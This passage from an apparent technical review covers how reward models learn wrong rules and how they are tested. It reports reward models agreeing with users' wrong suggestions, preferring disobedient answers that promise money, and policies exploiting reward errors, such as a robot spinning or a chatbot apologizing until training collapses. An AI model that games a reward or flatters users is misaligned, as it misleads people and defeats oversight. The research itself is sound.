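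The pattern of transfer between values depended more on the training method than on the base model. The tables had a correlation of about 0.9 when Liu and colleagues trained two different base models by the same method, but only about 0.65 when they trained one base model by both methods. This is compatible with the results for Gemma and Llama, since two models can start with different values and still respond to training in similar ways.

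### Two hundred answers about economics

A third experiment, also on language models rather than reward models, shows how far the effects of training on a narrow set of examples can spread. For *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) wrote 200 economics questions and two sets of answers in dry, academic prose. One set leaned right, for example by favoring markets over government intervention, and the other leaned left. They trained one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on each set.

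Both copies changed their views on subjects that the training did not cover, including criminal justice and the environment. Their views on everyday matters such as food and vacations also shifted, but less. Their answers to neutral questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely changed. When asked openly what it thought about various groups of people, the right-leaning copy made extreme statements 28% of the time, and the original model never did.

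The 200 answers fit the rules "lean right on economics" and "lean right on everything" equally well. As with the two rules about refusals, the model moved toward the broader one. That inference isn't absurd, because these opinions tend to go together in people. Someone who read 200 such answers by a stranger could make a reasonable guess about the stranger's views on crime. But a developer who wanted an economics assistant would not want the model to adopt the other opinions.

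One absurd result came from questions about physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork in the road. The right-leaning models preferred right, clockwise and starboard, and the left-leaning models preferred left and counterclockwise. The models showed no such effect for east and west, and the researchers suspect that the left-right effect is shallow.

Graham and colleagues put five of the training examples in the original model's instructions, instead of training it, to see how much of the shift was already available in the model. Its economics answers changed nearly as much as with training, but its answers on other subjects usually changed much less. The examples often showed which way training would push the model, so a developer could use them to preview the effects of training without having to train the model. However, they did not reveal the large effect that training had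 on some subjects.

The shift also appeared with more ordinary data. Training on 62 practical business questions, on topics such as pricing and revenue forecasts, produced a shift about three quarters as large. Even economics answers written to be balanced moved the model somewhat to the right. With Google's smaller Gemma 3 model, the shift was about half as large for the left-leaning answers and a fifth as large for the right-leaning ones.

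Mixing in an equal number of general-purpose examples only partly reduced the political shifts. The left-leaning copy kept about half of its shift and still differed from the original in all ten political categories, while the right-leaning copy differed in only two.

A reward model trained on comparisons of economics answers might learn similar links, but this experiment didn't test that. Graham and colleagues say in a poster about the work that they don't know the mechanism, though the models seem to adopt personas suggested by the data. They tested about 500 prompts in hand-picked categories, so they could only find shifts they had thought to look for.

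## Testing a reward model on unfamiliar cases

A developer who suspects that a reward model has learned the wrong rule can test it on cases unlike its training data. The choice of cases matters, because a wrong rule can also work well on an unfamiliar subject.

### Why a new subject is not enough

A developer might train a reward model on English answers to dangerous requests, then test it on dangerous requests in Spanish or ones that only a chemist would understand. If the model prefers the refusal every time, it has learned something more general than a list of English phrases. But the earlier rules "refusing is good" and "refusing dangerous requests is good" both predict a perfect score, so the result favors neither.

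Adding a few harmless questions changes little. If they make up 5% of the pairs, a model that always prefers refusals still scores 95%.

A poor score on a new subject is also hard to interpret. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) points out that each preference data set has its own prompts, response styles, annotation procedure and quirks. If accuracy falls from 90% on one data set to 65% on another, the model may have learned a wrong rule, the new subject may be too hard for it, or the two groups of raters may want different things.

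### Building a test that separates two rules

Discriminating examples remove most of this ambiguity. To build a test from them, a developer can work through five steps:

1. State the intended rule and a specific rival that fits the training data about as well.
2. Write pairs of answers on which the two rules disagree and people readily agree.
3. Keep the two answers alike in every other way. If the helpful answer about yogurt is much longer than the refusal, a model that merely likes long answers will pass.
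4. Add similar pairs on which the rules agree, to check that the model can handle the material.
5. Show the pairs to people as well, since the developer may be wrong about what they prefer.

A few dozen pairs are usually enough, because a model with the intended rule should get nearly all of them right and a model with the rival rule nearly all of them wrong. A score far below 50% is the clearest sign of a wrong rule, because a model that couldn't interpret the questions would still be right about half the time.

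The third step is difficult because rewriting an answer to add one feature tends to change others. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite each answer twice, first to add a feature such as flattery and then to remove it. They compared the two rewritten versions with each other because both contained whatever side effects rewriting has.

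Software can help with the first step. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a program that searches a data set for features that predict the labels. On RewardBench 2, a newer version of the RewardBench test, it found length, list formatting and apologetic refusals without being told to look for them. Among the safety questions, an apologetic refusal always predicted the label, so a reward model could get those pairs right just by detecting the apology. But the program can only find features that vary in the data, so it would not find the puppets.

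### A wrong rule or a lack of ability

A reward model can also fail a test because it can't tell which answer is better. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, separated the two explanations by comparing three accuracies on the same test:

- S is the accuracy of a reward model trained on some other task.
- T is the accuracy of a copy trained on examples of the test task itself, which estimates what the model is able to do.
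- Z is the accuracy of the base model without any preference training, when it picks whichever answer it finds more likely as text.

They then defined

$$\text{elicitation} = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad \text{differential elicitation} = \frac{S - Z}{T}$$

Elicitation is the share of cases the model judges correctly out of those it can judge correctly. Differential elicitation subtracts what the base model would have got right anyway.

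For example, a reward model trained to judge Python programs was tested on answers to science questions that explicitly asked for a wrong answer. It was right 42.4% of the time, compared with 18.4% for the base model and 95.2% for a copy trained on such questions. Elicitation was therefore 45% and differential elicitation 25%. Training on code had helped, but the model still failed on more than half of the cases it could have judged correctly.

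T is an imperfect measure of ability because training on the test task can teach the model a skill it lacked, or a shortcut. In some tests for flattery, the form of the prompt revealed the right answer, so Clymer and colleagues measured T on a version without those prompts.

Fein and colleagues used a simpler check when they tested whether reward models favor answers that agree with the user. They kept only the questions on which a model already ranked the right answer first, then added a user's wrong suggestion to the prompt. If the model then ranks the wrong answer above the right one, lack of knowledge is a poor explanation for the error.

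### Good transfer from a wrong rule

Clymer and colleagues built 69 pairs of a training task and a test task, which they called distribution shifts, and sorted them into eight categories. The shifts in six categories, which they called extreme, change the subject, difficulty or language, for example. The remaining shifts, which they called probing, each test for a particular wrong rule, such as "shorter answers are better". Most of the experiments used LLaMA-30B, a language model that Meta released in 2023, fine-tuned on about 650 examples.

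The reward models generalized well across the extreme shifts. One trained only on Python programming judged answers about US history with 84% accuracy, an elicitation of 87%. These results alone might suggest that the model had learned to recognize whether an answer follows the instruction.

The probing shifts suggest otherwise, even for models trained on the same kinds of data:

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | Accuracy if trained on the test task |
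|---|---|---|---|
| Python programs | US history | 84% | About 97% |
| Python programs | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 59% | 94% |
| Python programs | Science questions that ask for a wrong answer | 42% | 95% |
| Math | Offers of a reward for disobeying | 46% | 92% |
| Pattern puzzles | Trick questions with a tempting wrong answer | 13% | 100% |
| Pattern puzzles | Whether the answer repeats a user's mistake | 94% | 97% |

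In the best-known example, the prompt asks for the name of an animal that barks and says not to answer in capitals, even though answering in capitals would earn $100. Reward models often preferred the answer in capitals despite the clear instruction. The math-trained model's 46% in the table is close to chance, so it seems to have had no firm preference for obeying or disobeying once the prompt mentioned a reward. Clymer and colleagues suggest that such models judge whether an answer sounds like a person who might appear in internet text, and such a person might well take the money.

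People would call most of these errors obvious. The researchers paired plainly good answers with plainly bad ones, except in a few tests of finer differences in quality. A student who checked samples from seven of the data sets agreed with about 94% of the labels on average. Agreement was only 61% on the task of guessing which comment in an online debate had received more votes, where the right answer is largely a matter of taste. Errors on the trick questions are less obvious, because many people give the tempting answer themselves and see the mistake only when someone explains it.

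The reward model also tended to choose the answer that the base model rated more likely. It agreed with the base model on 70% of test cases, but chose the answer that followed the instruction on only 66%. Across the 69 shifts, the reward model's accuracy had a correlation of 0.7 with the base model's.

The reward model may have learned likelihood as a shortcut because the likelier answer was usually the right one in training. If so, it should make the same mistakes as a rule that always picks the likelier answer, most often where that rule had worked best in training, but the correlation was a weak 0.2. Clymer and colleagues lean toward another explanation, that the model more easily learns features common in pretraining text, such as a helpful and agreeable tone, though they call their evidence for this weak. The later finding that reward models inherit values from their base models is consistent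 with this explanation.

The researchers then chose 15 varied and difficult shifts as a benchmark. Standard fine-tuning reached 94% accuracy on data like the training data, but its average differential elicitation on the test tasks was only 4%, when about 48% was possible. The best alternative used the model's internal activations to find a direction that separates good answers from bad ones. It reached 86% accuracy on familiar data and a differential elicitation of 12%, but it still did no better than chance, or barely better, on six of the 15 shifts. The researchers picked these shifts partly because standard fine-tuning did badly on them, so the 4% shows how bad the failures can be but is weak evidence of how common they are.

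Larger models did better on the extreme shifts, but on average they did no better on the probing ones. This is what we would expect from mismatched priors, though the models ranged only from 3 to 30 billion parameters and are now old.

In a further experiment, the number of discriminating examples needed to correct the model depended on the shift. For most shifts the researchers tried, replacing 6 of the 650 training examples with examples of the test task completely changed the outcome. But when the better answer was always the shorter one in training and the longer one in the test, the model still preferred short answers even with about 65 such replacements. It fit its training data almost perfectly, so it may have memorized the replacements as exceptions.

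### Rewordings that flip the verdict

Another kind of test changes only the wording. If a rewording keeps the meaning of both answers, people should still prefer the same one, so the developer can reuse the old labels. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) defines a flip as a case where people prefer answer A to answer B both before and after a rewording, and the reward model R agrees before but not after:

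$$R(A) > R(B) \quad \text{but} \quad R(A_{\text{reworded}}) < R(B_{\text{reworded}})$$

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 such changes to RewardBench, including paraphrases, typing errors and extra quotation marks, and tested ten leading reward models on the results. All ten lost accuracy. In many cases they fell below chance on the more adversarial changes, such as adding the comment "bad" to every line of the correct program and "good" to every line of the wrong one.

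In every math problem in the benchmark, the correct solution put its final answer in a box, and the incorrect solution put it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy could fall from more than 95% to 73%. High scores on the original benchmark therefore couldn't show whether a model was checking the math or looking for the box.

The experiments in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* actively searched for flips. A program found the words that most affected the score, and GPT-4o replaced them with others of similar meaning. This went on for up to 15 rounds or until the verdict flipped. The results for two strong reward models from 2025 were:

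| Reward model | Flips on safety conversations | Flips on factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 41% | 63% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 4B | 38% | 64% |

These figures count only pairs that the model originally ranked correctly, and they show how often some rewording can reverse that ranking. Searching for such a rewording is a mild form of optimizing against the model. An ordinary paraphrase has a much smaller effect. In Wu and colleagues' tests of a reward model trained in the standard way, paraphrasing lowered accuracy by 5 to 12 percentage points, depending on the type of question.

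Some of the rewordings may also have changed more than the words. In one example, rewording added "Wow" to the start of a sympathetic reply to someone who drinks to relieve stress and made its tone breezier, and a reader could reasonably like it a little less. Many of the safety pairs were probably close calls, since the two models ranked only 62% and 64% of them correctly before any change. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained ten models on the same collection of conversations and found that none separated preferred from rejected answers well, partly because annotators have different tastes.

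If a change in wording keeps the meaning the same but flips the model's preference, the model has made an obvious error. Two people can disagree about which reply is better, but neither would change sides over a synonym. The developer can't tell from the flip alone which rule the model follows, so they still have to look for a pattern in the words that caused it.

### Length, flattery and formatting

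The best-known wrong rules concern the style of an answer, and for some of them people share the bias.

A bias toward longer answers is the oldest example, and it has partly reversed. Fein and colleagues gave five reward models grade-school math problems with a correct answer of about 170 words, an incorrect one of about 180, and a version of the correct one padded to about 480. A model that judges correctness should choose the correct answer over the incorrect one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded. An older reward model did no better than chance when the correct answer was short, but usually chose the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer models were more likely to choose the incorrect answer when the correct one was padded. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. Choosing a wrong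 answer because it is shorter is an obvious error, and developers now have to test for bias toward both longer and shorter answers.

The same five models gave lower scores to answers that expressed uncertainty. Their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when a correct answer began with a statement that the writer wasn't entirely sure. All five also scored confident wrong answers higher than hesitant wrong ones, a ranking few people would defend once they knew that both answers were wrong.

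For flattery, the verdict depends on the question. Fein and colleagues' test used questions with a known answer that the model could already rank correctly:

| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong suggestion | Agrees with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Allen AI, Llama 3.1 8B | 58% | Nearly 100% |
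| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |

The right-hand column is a control. The Allen AI model nearly always accepts a correct suggestion and usually accepts an incorrect one, as it would if it followed a rule of agreeing with the user. The DeBERTa model, the older model from the length test, accepts both about equally often, so it may just be easily confused. Two of the models share a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, but one accepts incorrect suggestions almost twice as often as the other, so differences in their later training probably matter.

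Agreeing that a wrong answer is right is an obvious error, but flattery in reply to an opinion is closer to a matter of taste. Bharadwaj and colleagues wrote 100 prompts that express an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy, and asked three people to judge each pair of replies. People preferred the flattering reply about half the time. Four reward models preferred it slightly less often, while chatbots acting as judges preferred it in 75–85% of cases. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that human annotators systematically reward flattery.

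The reward models chose flattery almost as often as people did, but often in different replies. They differed from the human majority on about 41% of the flattery pairs, while random choices would differ on 50%.

Bharadwaj and colleagues ran the same test for other features of style. The reward models disagreed with people least about lists, on only about 15% of pairs. In a sample of the training data where only one answer had a list, raters had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time, so the models share this preference with people. For needless jargon and for vague claims, the models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs, which is worse than chance. Someone who asks about the benefits of exercise would probably find a sentence about "hemodynamic homeostasis" silly. But across all five features, people's choices had only a weak negative correlation with the feature, at −0.12,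 compared with +0.36 for the choices of a strong reward model. On average, then, people only mildly disliked what the model clearly favored, and most of these errors are too small to call absurd.

Style can also hide differences in content. Many reward models scored close to chance on the hardest setting of RM-Bench, a benchmark that controls for style, according to results cited in *SteerRM* (2026). The differences in content are subtle, so some of those errors would be obvious only to a careful reader.

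### Preferences that the user states

People differ in taste, but a reward model can still be wrong if it ignores what a particular user asked for. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested this with 1,097 tasks. For each task, language models wrote four answers that differed in style, such as how formal, technical or detailed they were. They then wrote four prompts, each of which made a different answer the best choice. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation to give teenagers at a community safety workshop.

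This design is a good test because each answer is right for one prompt and wrong for the other three. A model that always preferred the same kind of answer, such as the most formal one, would do no better than guessing. It would pick the best of the four answers exactly 25% of the time and get exactly half of the paired comparisons right.

Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models, including chatbots used as judges. The highest accuracy was 70% for picking the better of two answers and 49% for picking the best of four. They also reworded each prompt twice and counted how often a model ranked all four answers in the same order for all three versions. Even the most consistent models did so only about 60% of the time. This test is demanding, since random rankings would pass it less than 0.2% of the time.

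Consistency alone doesn't make a reward model good, because a model that ignored the prompt would be perfectly consistent. Two models trained by direct preference optimization were nearly as consistent as the best reward models but picked the right answer only about 30% of the time, which looks a lot like a fixed preference for certain answers regardless of the prompt. Greater size didn't ensure consistency. A chatbot with 235 billion parameters, asked to rank all four answers at once, was about as accurate as the best 8-billion-parameter reward model but gave consistent rankings only 16% of the time.

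These failures are milder than preferring a wrong date or a disobedient answer. Which style is best is a matter of taste until the user states a preference. After that, most people would call the legal definition a poor answer for teenagers rather than an absurd one. Language models wrote the prompts and answers, and Zhou and Li checked a random fifth of the data by hand. People might not always choose the intended answer, so the best achievable score is probably below 100%.

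## Testing a learned reward by optimizing it

A fixed test contains only the cases somebody chose for it. When a developer trains a system to score highly on a reward model, the system produces its own cases, and it produces more and more of whatever scores well.

Suppose a reward model scores most answers sensibly but scores one in a thousand far too high. A test on 500 random answers has a 61% chance of including none of these overrated answers, and the best of 16 answers will rarely be one. But a search that generates 5,000 answers and picks the highest-scoring one will pick an overrated answer more than 99% of the time. Training goes further, because it changes the system until overrated answers become common. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) points out that optimization amplifies the errors that held-out accuracy averages over.

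The worst errors also tend to lie far from the training data, where the score depends on the learner's prior. A search for high scores tends to end up there, as one would expect from Russell's remark about unconstrained variables. The score then keeps rising while the quality people care about stalls or falls, which researchers call over-optimization.

### Three robots that fail after a good test score

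Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, using three simulated robot tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to move its tip to a target. In the other two, a robot arm feeds a person with a spoon or scratches an itch on a person's arm. Each task has a known true reward, so the researchers could measure exactly how well a robot did.

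The researchers first trained a robot on the true reward, then made it act at random some of the time to get attempts of varying quality. They formed 52,326 pairs from 324 attempts, and a program labeled each pair by the true reward. A small neural network learned a reward from these comparisons. The researchers tested the learned reward on pairs from 60 other attempts, then trained a new robot on it for a million steps.

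| Task | Accuracy on test pairs | Success when trained on the learned reward | Success when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned reward might have been fine, and training might have failed to find behavior that it scores highly. To check, Tien and colleagues scored both robots with both rewards.

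| Task | Learned reward: robot trained on it | Learned reward: robot trained on the true reward | True reward: robot trained on the learned reward | True reward: robot trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 45.0 | 3.4 | −42.7 | −5.6 |
| Feeding | 277.2 | 124.0 | −27.4 | 128.9 |
| Itch scratching | 16.6 | 10.3 | −47.2 | 248.4 |

In every task, the learned reward gave the worse robot the higher score, so the fault was in the reward rather than the optimizer.

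The check can also show that a failure came from the optimizer rather than the learned reward. In HalfCheetah, a running task, the robot trained on the learned reward succeeded 33% of the time, compared with 86% for the robot trained on the true reward. But the learned reward gave the more successful robot a score of 816 and the less successful one 191, so the optimizer had failed to find behavior that the learned reward rated more highly. The true reward in this task depends almost entirely on forward speed, which was directly available to the network as an input.

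Increasing the number of preference comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate from 6% to 60% on the feeding task, but only from 4% to 10% on Reacher and from 0% to 1% on itch scratching.

The Reacher robot folded its arm and spun as fast as it could. On the test pairs, the learned reward had correctly ranked a folded arm below a successful reach. But in the training attempts, joint speed was weakly correlated with reward, so the network gave speed a small positive weight. Spinning raised the speed so far beyond anything in the training data that the reward gained from speed exceeded the reward lost by missing the target.

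### The spoon behind the head

The feeding robot learned to move the spoon toward the person's mouth and then past it, behind their head, which anyone would recognize as an error.

In a simplified version, let d be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth, with negative values behind the head. Suppose people want the spoon close to the mouth, so the true reward is −|d|. If every training attempt keeps the spoon in front, at distances from 0 to 10, the rule −d gives the same scores.

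| Spoon position | d | Learned reward, −d | True reward, −\|d\| |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far in front | 10 | −10 | −10 |
| Close in front | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Behind the head | −5 | +5 | −5 |

The two rules rank every training pair alike but disagree about the last row. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the learned reward implies a 99.3% chance that people prefer the spoon behind the head to the spoon at the mouth, while the true reward implies a 0.7% chance.

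A robot that only chose among recorded attempts would do well under either rule, because the best recorded position is d = 0. The error matters once the robot can find new positions. Under −d, each unit past the mouth earns another point, so training keeps pushing the spoon backward until the arm can't reach any farther.

In the actual data, a few attempts may have gone behind the head, but too few to lower the test accuracy much.

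### What made the errors worse

Tien and colleagues then varied the setup to see what made such errors worse.

Distractor features are inputs that have nothing to do with the true reward. In Reacher, these include the joint angles and speeds. The more of them the network received, the worse the robot did, and removing them all improved its performance greatly. Removing distractors did not help in feeding, because there the network learned the wrong function of a feature people do care about, the spoon's position relative to the mouth.

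Labeling errors also made robots perform worse, even when the reward model's test accuracy stayed high. In one comparison, reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse robots than models that were trained on less data and had 98.5% accuracy. A simulated rater who chose with Bradley–Terry noise mislabeled only about 3% of pairs, yet collecting more of these comparisons seemed to make the robot worse. More data is guaranteed to average out random errors only on cases like the training data, and the robot had reached different cases. In the feeding task, the reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward than the one learned from clean labels on the reward model's training data, but farther from it on the cases that robots reached during their own training.

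Leaving relevant information out of the reward network's input did the most damage. In the feeding task, the robot succeeded 97% of the time when the input included everything relevant, but only 4% of the time when it left out information about the food. The robot then brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A robot trained on the true reward, with the same limited input, still succeeded 99% of the time.

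A larger reward network didn't reliably help. On the itch-scratching task, neither more data nor a larger network was enough, but performance rose sharply once the network received an extra input indicating whether the robot had scratched properly.

The researchers also briefly tried two common remedies. The first, a penalty for leaving the training data, made matters worse because the robot found behavior that fooled the classifier used to detect such departures. The second was to add comparisons of the new robot's own attempts over 50 rounds, but the robot still did poorly. Each round added only ten attempts and a little training, so this is weak evidence against the second remedy.

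### Later work on reward confusion

Chance can determine whether a learner confuses two features. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid worlds to test this. In three of them, an agent walks to a goal while carrying a glass of water. The water ripples when the agent moves and settles when the agent stops. In attempts where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops there, "reach the goal" and "keep the water still" predict the same choices.

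In a version with lava, agents trained in the standard way earned an average of 8.7 points, with a standard deviation of 12.8 across five random seeds. Chen and colleagues attribute most of this variation to how often the reward model learned the wrong goal. Their method, which picks informative attempts and ranks each one against all earlier attempts, raised the average to 17.7 and cut the standard deviation to 2.0. The statistical evidence for an improvement was modest, and two other methods for choosing informative comparisons often did no better than the standard one.

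Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) measured the same kind of confusion in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, using robots that had to handle the larger of two cubes. In training for the picking task, the larger cube was always red. The reward model ranked 98% of ordinary test pairs correctly, but only 54% after the researchers swapped the colors. When the model used camera images instead of exact positions, the swap lowered its accuracy from 83% to 17%, so it was mostly following the color.

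Increasing the number of comparisons per task from 200 to 2,000 barely helped the standard methods. Adding a short reason to each comparison ("the cube is larger") raised accuracy after the swap from 54% to 82%, and accuracy was 78% when only a quarter of the comparisons had reasons. A program wrote these reasons, so they were always correct, but real raters' reasons might not be.

### Language models trained against reward models

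In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton described the typical pattern for language models. The reward model's score kept rising, while a second measure of quality rose and then fell. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that the second measure was itself a fixed reward model, used in place of human judges.

The same pattern appears in recent experiments with newer methods. Many reward models are now generative, meaning they write out a judgment instead of only giving a score. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, compared two of these judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. They used each judge to train the same 8-billion-parameter chatbot. The reward rose steadily both times, but while the chatbot trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on separate tests of science, coding and general tasks, the one trained with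 RRM-32B collapsed.

The judges differed in how often they reached the right verdict for a bad reason, such as preferring a kind reply because it used bullet points. On one benchmark, this happened in 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts and 40% of Qwen3-14B's. Across the reward models that Lai and colleagues used for training, accuracy correlated with the resulting chatbots' performance at only 0.22 to 0.38, while the share of verdicts that were right for a good reason correlated with it at above 0.9. These correlations come from fewer than ten reward models. Another language model assessed the reasons, and a judge's written reason may not be what determined its verdict.

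Training with a more accurate judge can produce a worse model. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to write stories, using judges that either reasoned before answering or answered at once. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of stories, but in seven of eight matched settings, the judges that answered at once produced the better writer at its peak. An earlier version of one reasoning judge also produced a better writer than the final version did, although its accuracy was 79.2% and the final version's was 82.3%.

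In another run with a reasoning judge, the writer's rating peaked at 803 and then fell about 300 points to 501. On the usual scale for such ratings, a lead of that size means winning about 85% of comparisons. A writer trained with the untrained judge, which was only about 60% accurate, never peaked as high but finished slightly ahead, at 542.

The larger learned judge that gave these ratings also answered immediately, so it may have favored judges like itself. When Raychev and colleagues had a different language model compare some of the best stories, it chose those from the answer-only side in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to confirm the result.

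The ratings also did not capture repetition across the stories. In one of the settings where the answer-only judge did better, 94% of the stories the writer produced at its peak began with the same line. A person reading ten of them would notice immediately. But a judge compares two stories at a time, and a line that appears in both gives neither an advantage.

OpenAI had a similar problem in its released models, which increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors from GPT-5.1 on. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains that the company had unknowingly given these metaphors high rewards when training a "Nerdy" personality, and that the habit didn't lower a test score, as bugs usually do. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but two thirds of the goblin mentions, and further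 training spread the habit. One goblin can be charming, so a rater who sees a single answer has little reason to object. The faulty reward may not have come from a model of people's choices, but optimization multiplied a small bonus in the same way.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a worse case, in which a reward model had accidentally learned to score apologies highly. The chatbot trained with it apologized more and more until training collapsed.

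Some reward models withstand optimization better than others. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), training against a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to make answers longer, while a 72-billion-parameter one kept their length much more stable. Fixed benchmarks are more useful when the reward is optimized only lightly. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that its scores strongly predict how well a reward model picks the best of several answers. For full training, results also depended on whether the chatbot and the reward model came from the same model family.

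Optimizing an imperfect reward model doesn't always make the results worse. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that some wrong rankings are harmless to training or even help it, which partly explains why a reward model's accuracy is a poor predictor of training results. A version of accuracy that weights each error by its likely harm usually predicted results better, though sometimes still weakly.

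### How far the robot results carry over

The robot examples help explain how these failures happen, but they are a poor guide to how severe the failures usually are, because their reward networks were tiny and started with no knowledge of heads or mouths. A reward model built from a large language model would probably not make the spoon error, though it can still overvalue apologies.

Language models also tend to improve before they get worse, if they get worse at all. When Lai and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter chatbot with an untrained copy of itself as the judge, its average test score rose from 53.9 to 58.1. Developers usually penalize a chatbot for moving far from where it started, which limits how much worse it can get. But Raychev and colleagues got their best ratings with the weakest penalty they tried, so a strong penalty can also prevent real improvement.

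The robot experiments have a true reward to check against, which the language-model studies lack. A chatbot's developer can still adapt the check that Tien and colleagues used, by showing people the chatbot's highest-scoring answers next to good answers from another source. If people clearly prefer the other answers but the reward model scores the chatbot's higher, the reward model is at fault. If the reward model also scores the other answers higher, the training failed to find the answers it rewards most.

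### Searching for errors on purpose

Developers can also use optimization to find a reward model's errors before relying on it. To do this, Formenti and colleagues train two language models and a group of preference models fitted to the same kind of data. The first language model answers a prompt. The second sees that answer and writes an alternative, trying to make the preference models disagree about the pair as much as possible. The first learns to write answers that leave little room for disagreement, so the second must find new weaknesses. People can then judge the resulting pairs.

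The researchers count a pair as an error only if the group's average prediction reverses a clear preference. In small experiments that used a program in place of people, the trained models found more such errors than untrained ones.

Disagreement among preference models is an imperfect signal, because they can all be wrong in the same way. If they had all learned −d, they would all reward placing the spoon behind the head. So a developer should also read a batch of the highest-scoring answers to different prompts together, which would have exposed both the goblins and the repeated opening line.

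## Deciding whether a surprising verdict is an error

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One program produced rules that people could read. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a rule, learned from patient records, that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger for someone with pneumonia, but the rule described the records correctly. Patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. If a hospital had used the rule to send them home, they would have lost the care that lowered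 their death rate.

The project's neural networks were more accurate than its readable models, and the researchers assumed the networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, but they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. The networks might, for instance, have rated pregnant women as low risk because those women also received aggressive care. So the project chose logistic regression, whose weights people can inspect.

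Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of readable model to the records of 14,199 patients from the project and found the asthma pattern again. The model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that these patients, too, got earlier or more aggressive care.

### Three questions about a surprising pattern

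One check is whether the pattern is true of the data. The asthma rule is true of the data, but the same model also gave patients over 100 a lower risk than patients in their nineties. Caruana and colleagues suspect that this was mild overfitting, since very few patients were older than 95.

*Does it hold when someone acts on it?* Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of asthma patients die in intensive care and 25% would die at home. If 95% of them go to intensive care, the records show

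$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma}) = 0.95 \times 0.05 + 0.05 \times 0.25 = 0.06$$

About 11% of all patients in the records died, and a model would correctly learn that asthma patients die about half as often. If the hospital then sent all asthma patients home, 25% would die. If every asthma patient had gone to intensive care, the records would contain no evidence of that 25% death rate, just as comparisons of people with chairs contain no evidence about dolls. Collecting that evidence would mean withholding care from patients, which Caruana (2017) points out would be unethical.

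Whether a surprising verdict is an error depends partly on whether it answers what people wanted to know. Someone estimating how many pneumonia patients will die next year under current care can use the asthma rule as it is, but a doctor deciding whom to admit needs to know what would happen to patients without that care.

A pattern can also hold when someone acts on it, yet concern something other than what people want. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues, 2025) describes two methods of choosing words from the same language model. The first method's text did resemble human writing more, scoring 87% to 83% on a standard measure. But readers wanted text that made sense, and about two thirds of human evaluators found the second method's text more coherent.

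### Tests for an obvious error

Hospitals can count deaths, but a developer of a reward model usually has only people's reactions to check it against. A reaction is good evidence of an obvious error if it passes three tests:

- People from different groups agree that the verdict is wrong.
- They still think so after reflecting on it and hearing the best explanation for it.
- A fact missing from the data accounts for the model's mistake.

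The asthma rule passes all three tests as a guide to admissions. People can doubt it without medical training. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the project's doctors decided after careful thought that the rule was probably a true pattern in the data, but they still considered asthma a serious risk. The missing fact is the intensive care that patients with asthma received, which this account presents as the doctors' probable explanation and the 2015 paper states as fact.

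A surprising verdict isn't an obvious error when people disagree about the right choice. In an experiment reported in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025), 300 Americans decided how many of 100 tokens to give to a stranger. They gave 27 on average, but their choices varied widely, with a standard deviation of 26. OpenAI's GPT-4o, asked to choose on behalf of a user, gave 49. Someone who would keep every token might find that ridiculous, while someone who always splits evenly would see nothing odd in it. GPT-4o's choice may still be wrong for a particular user.

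**An objection that doesn't survive reflection.** Suppose a woman picks a cheap apartment over a large one, the large one over a central one, and the central one over the cheap one. Scores that fit all three choices would need

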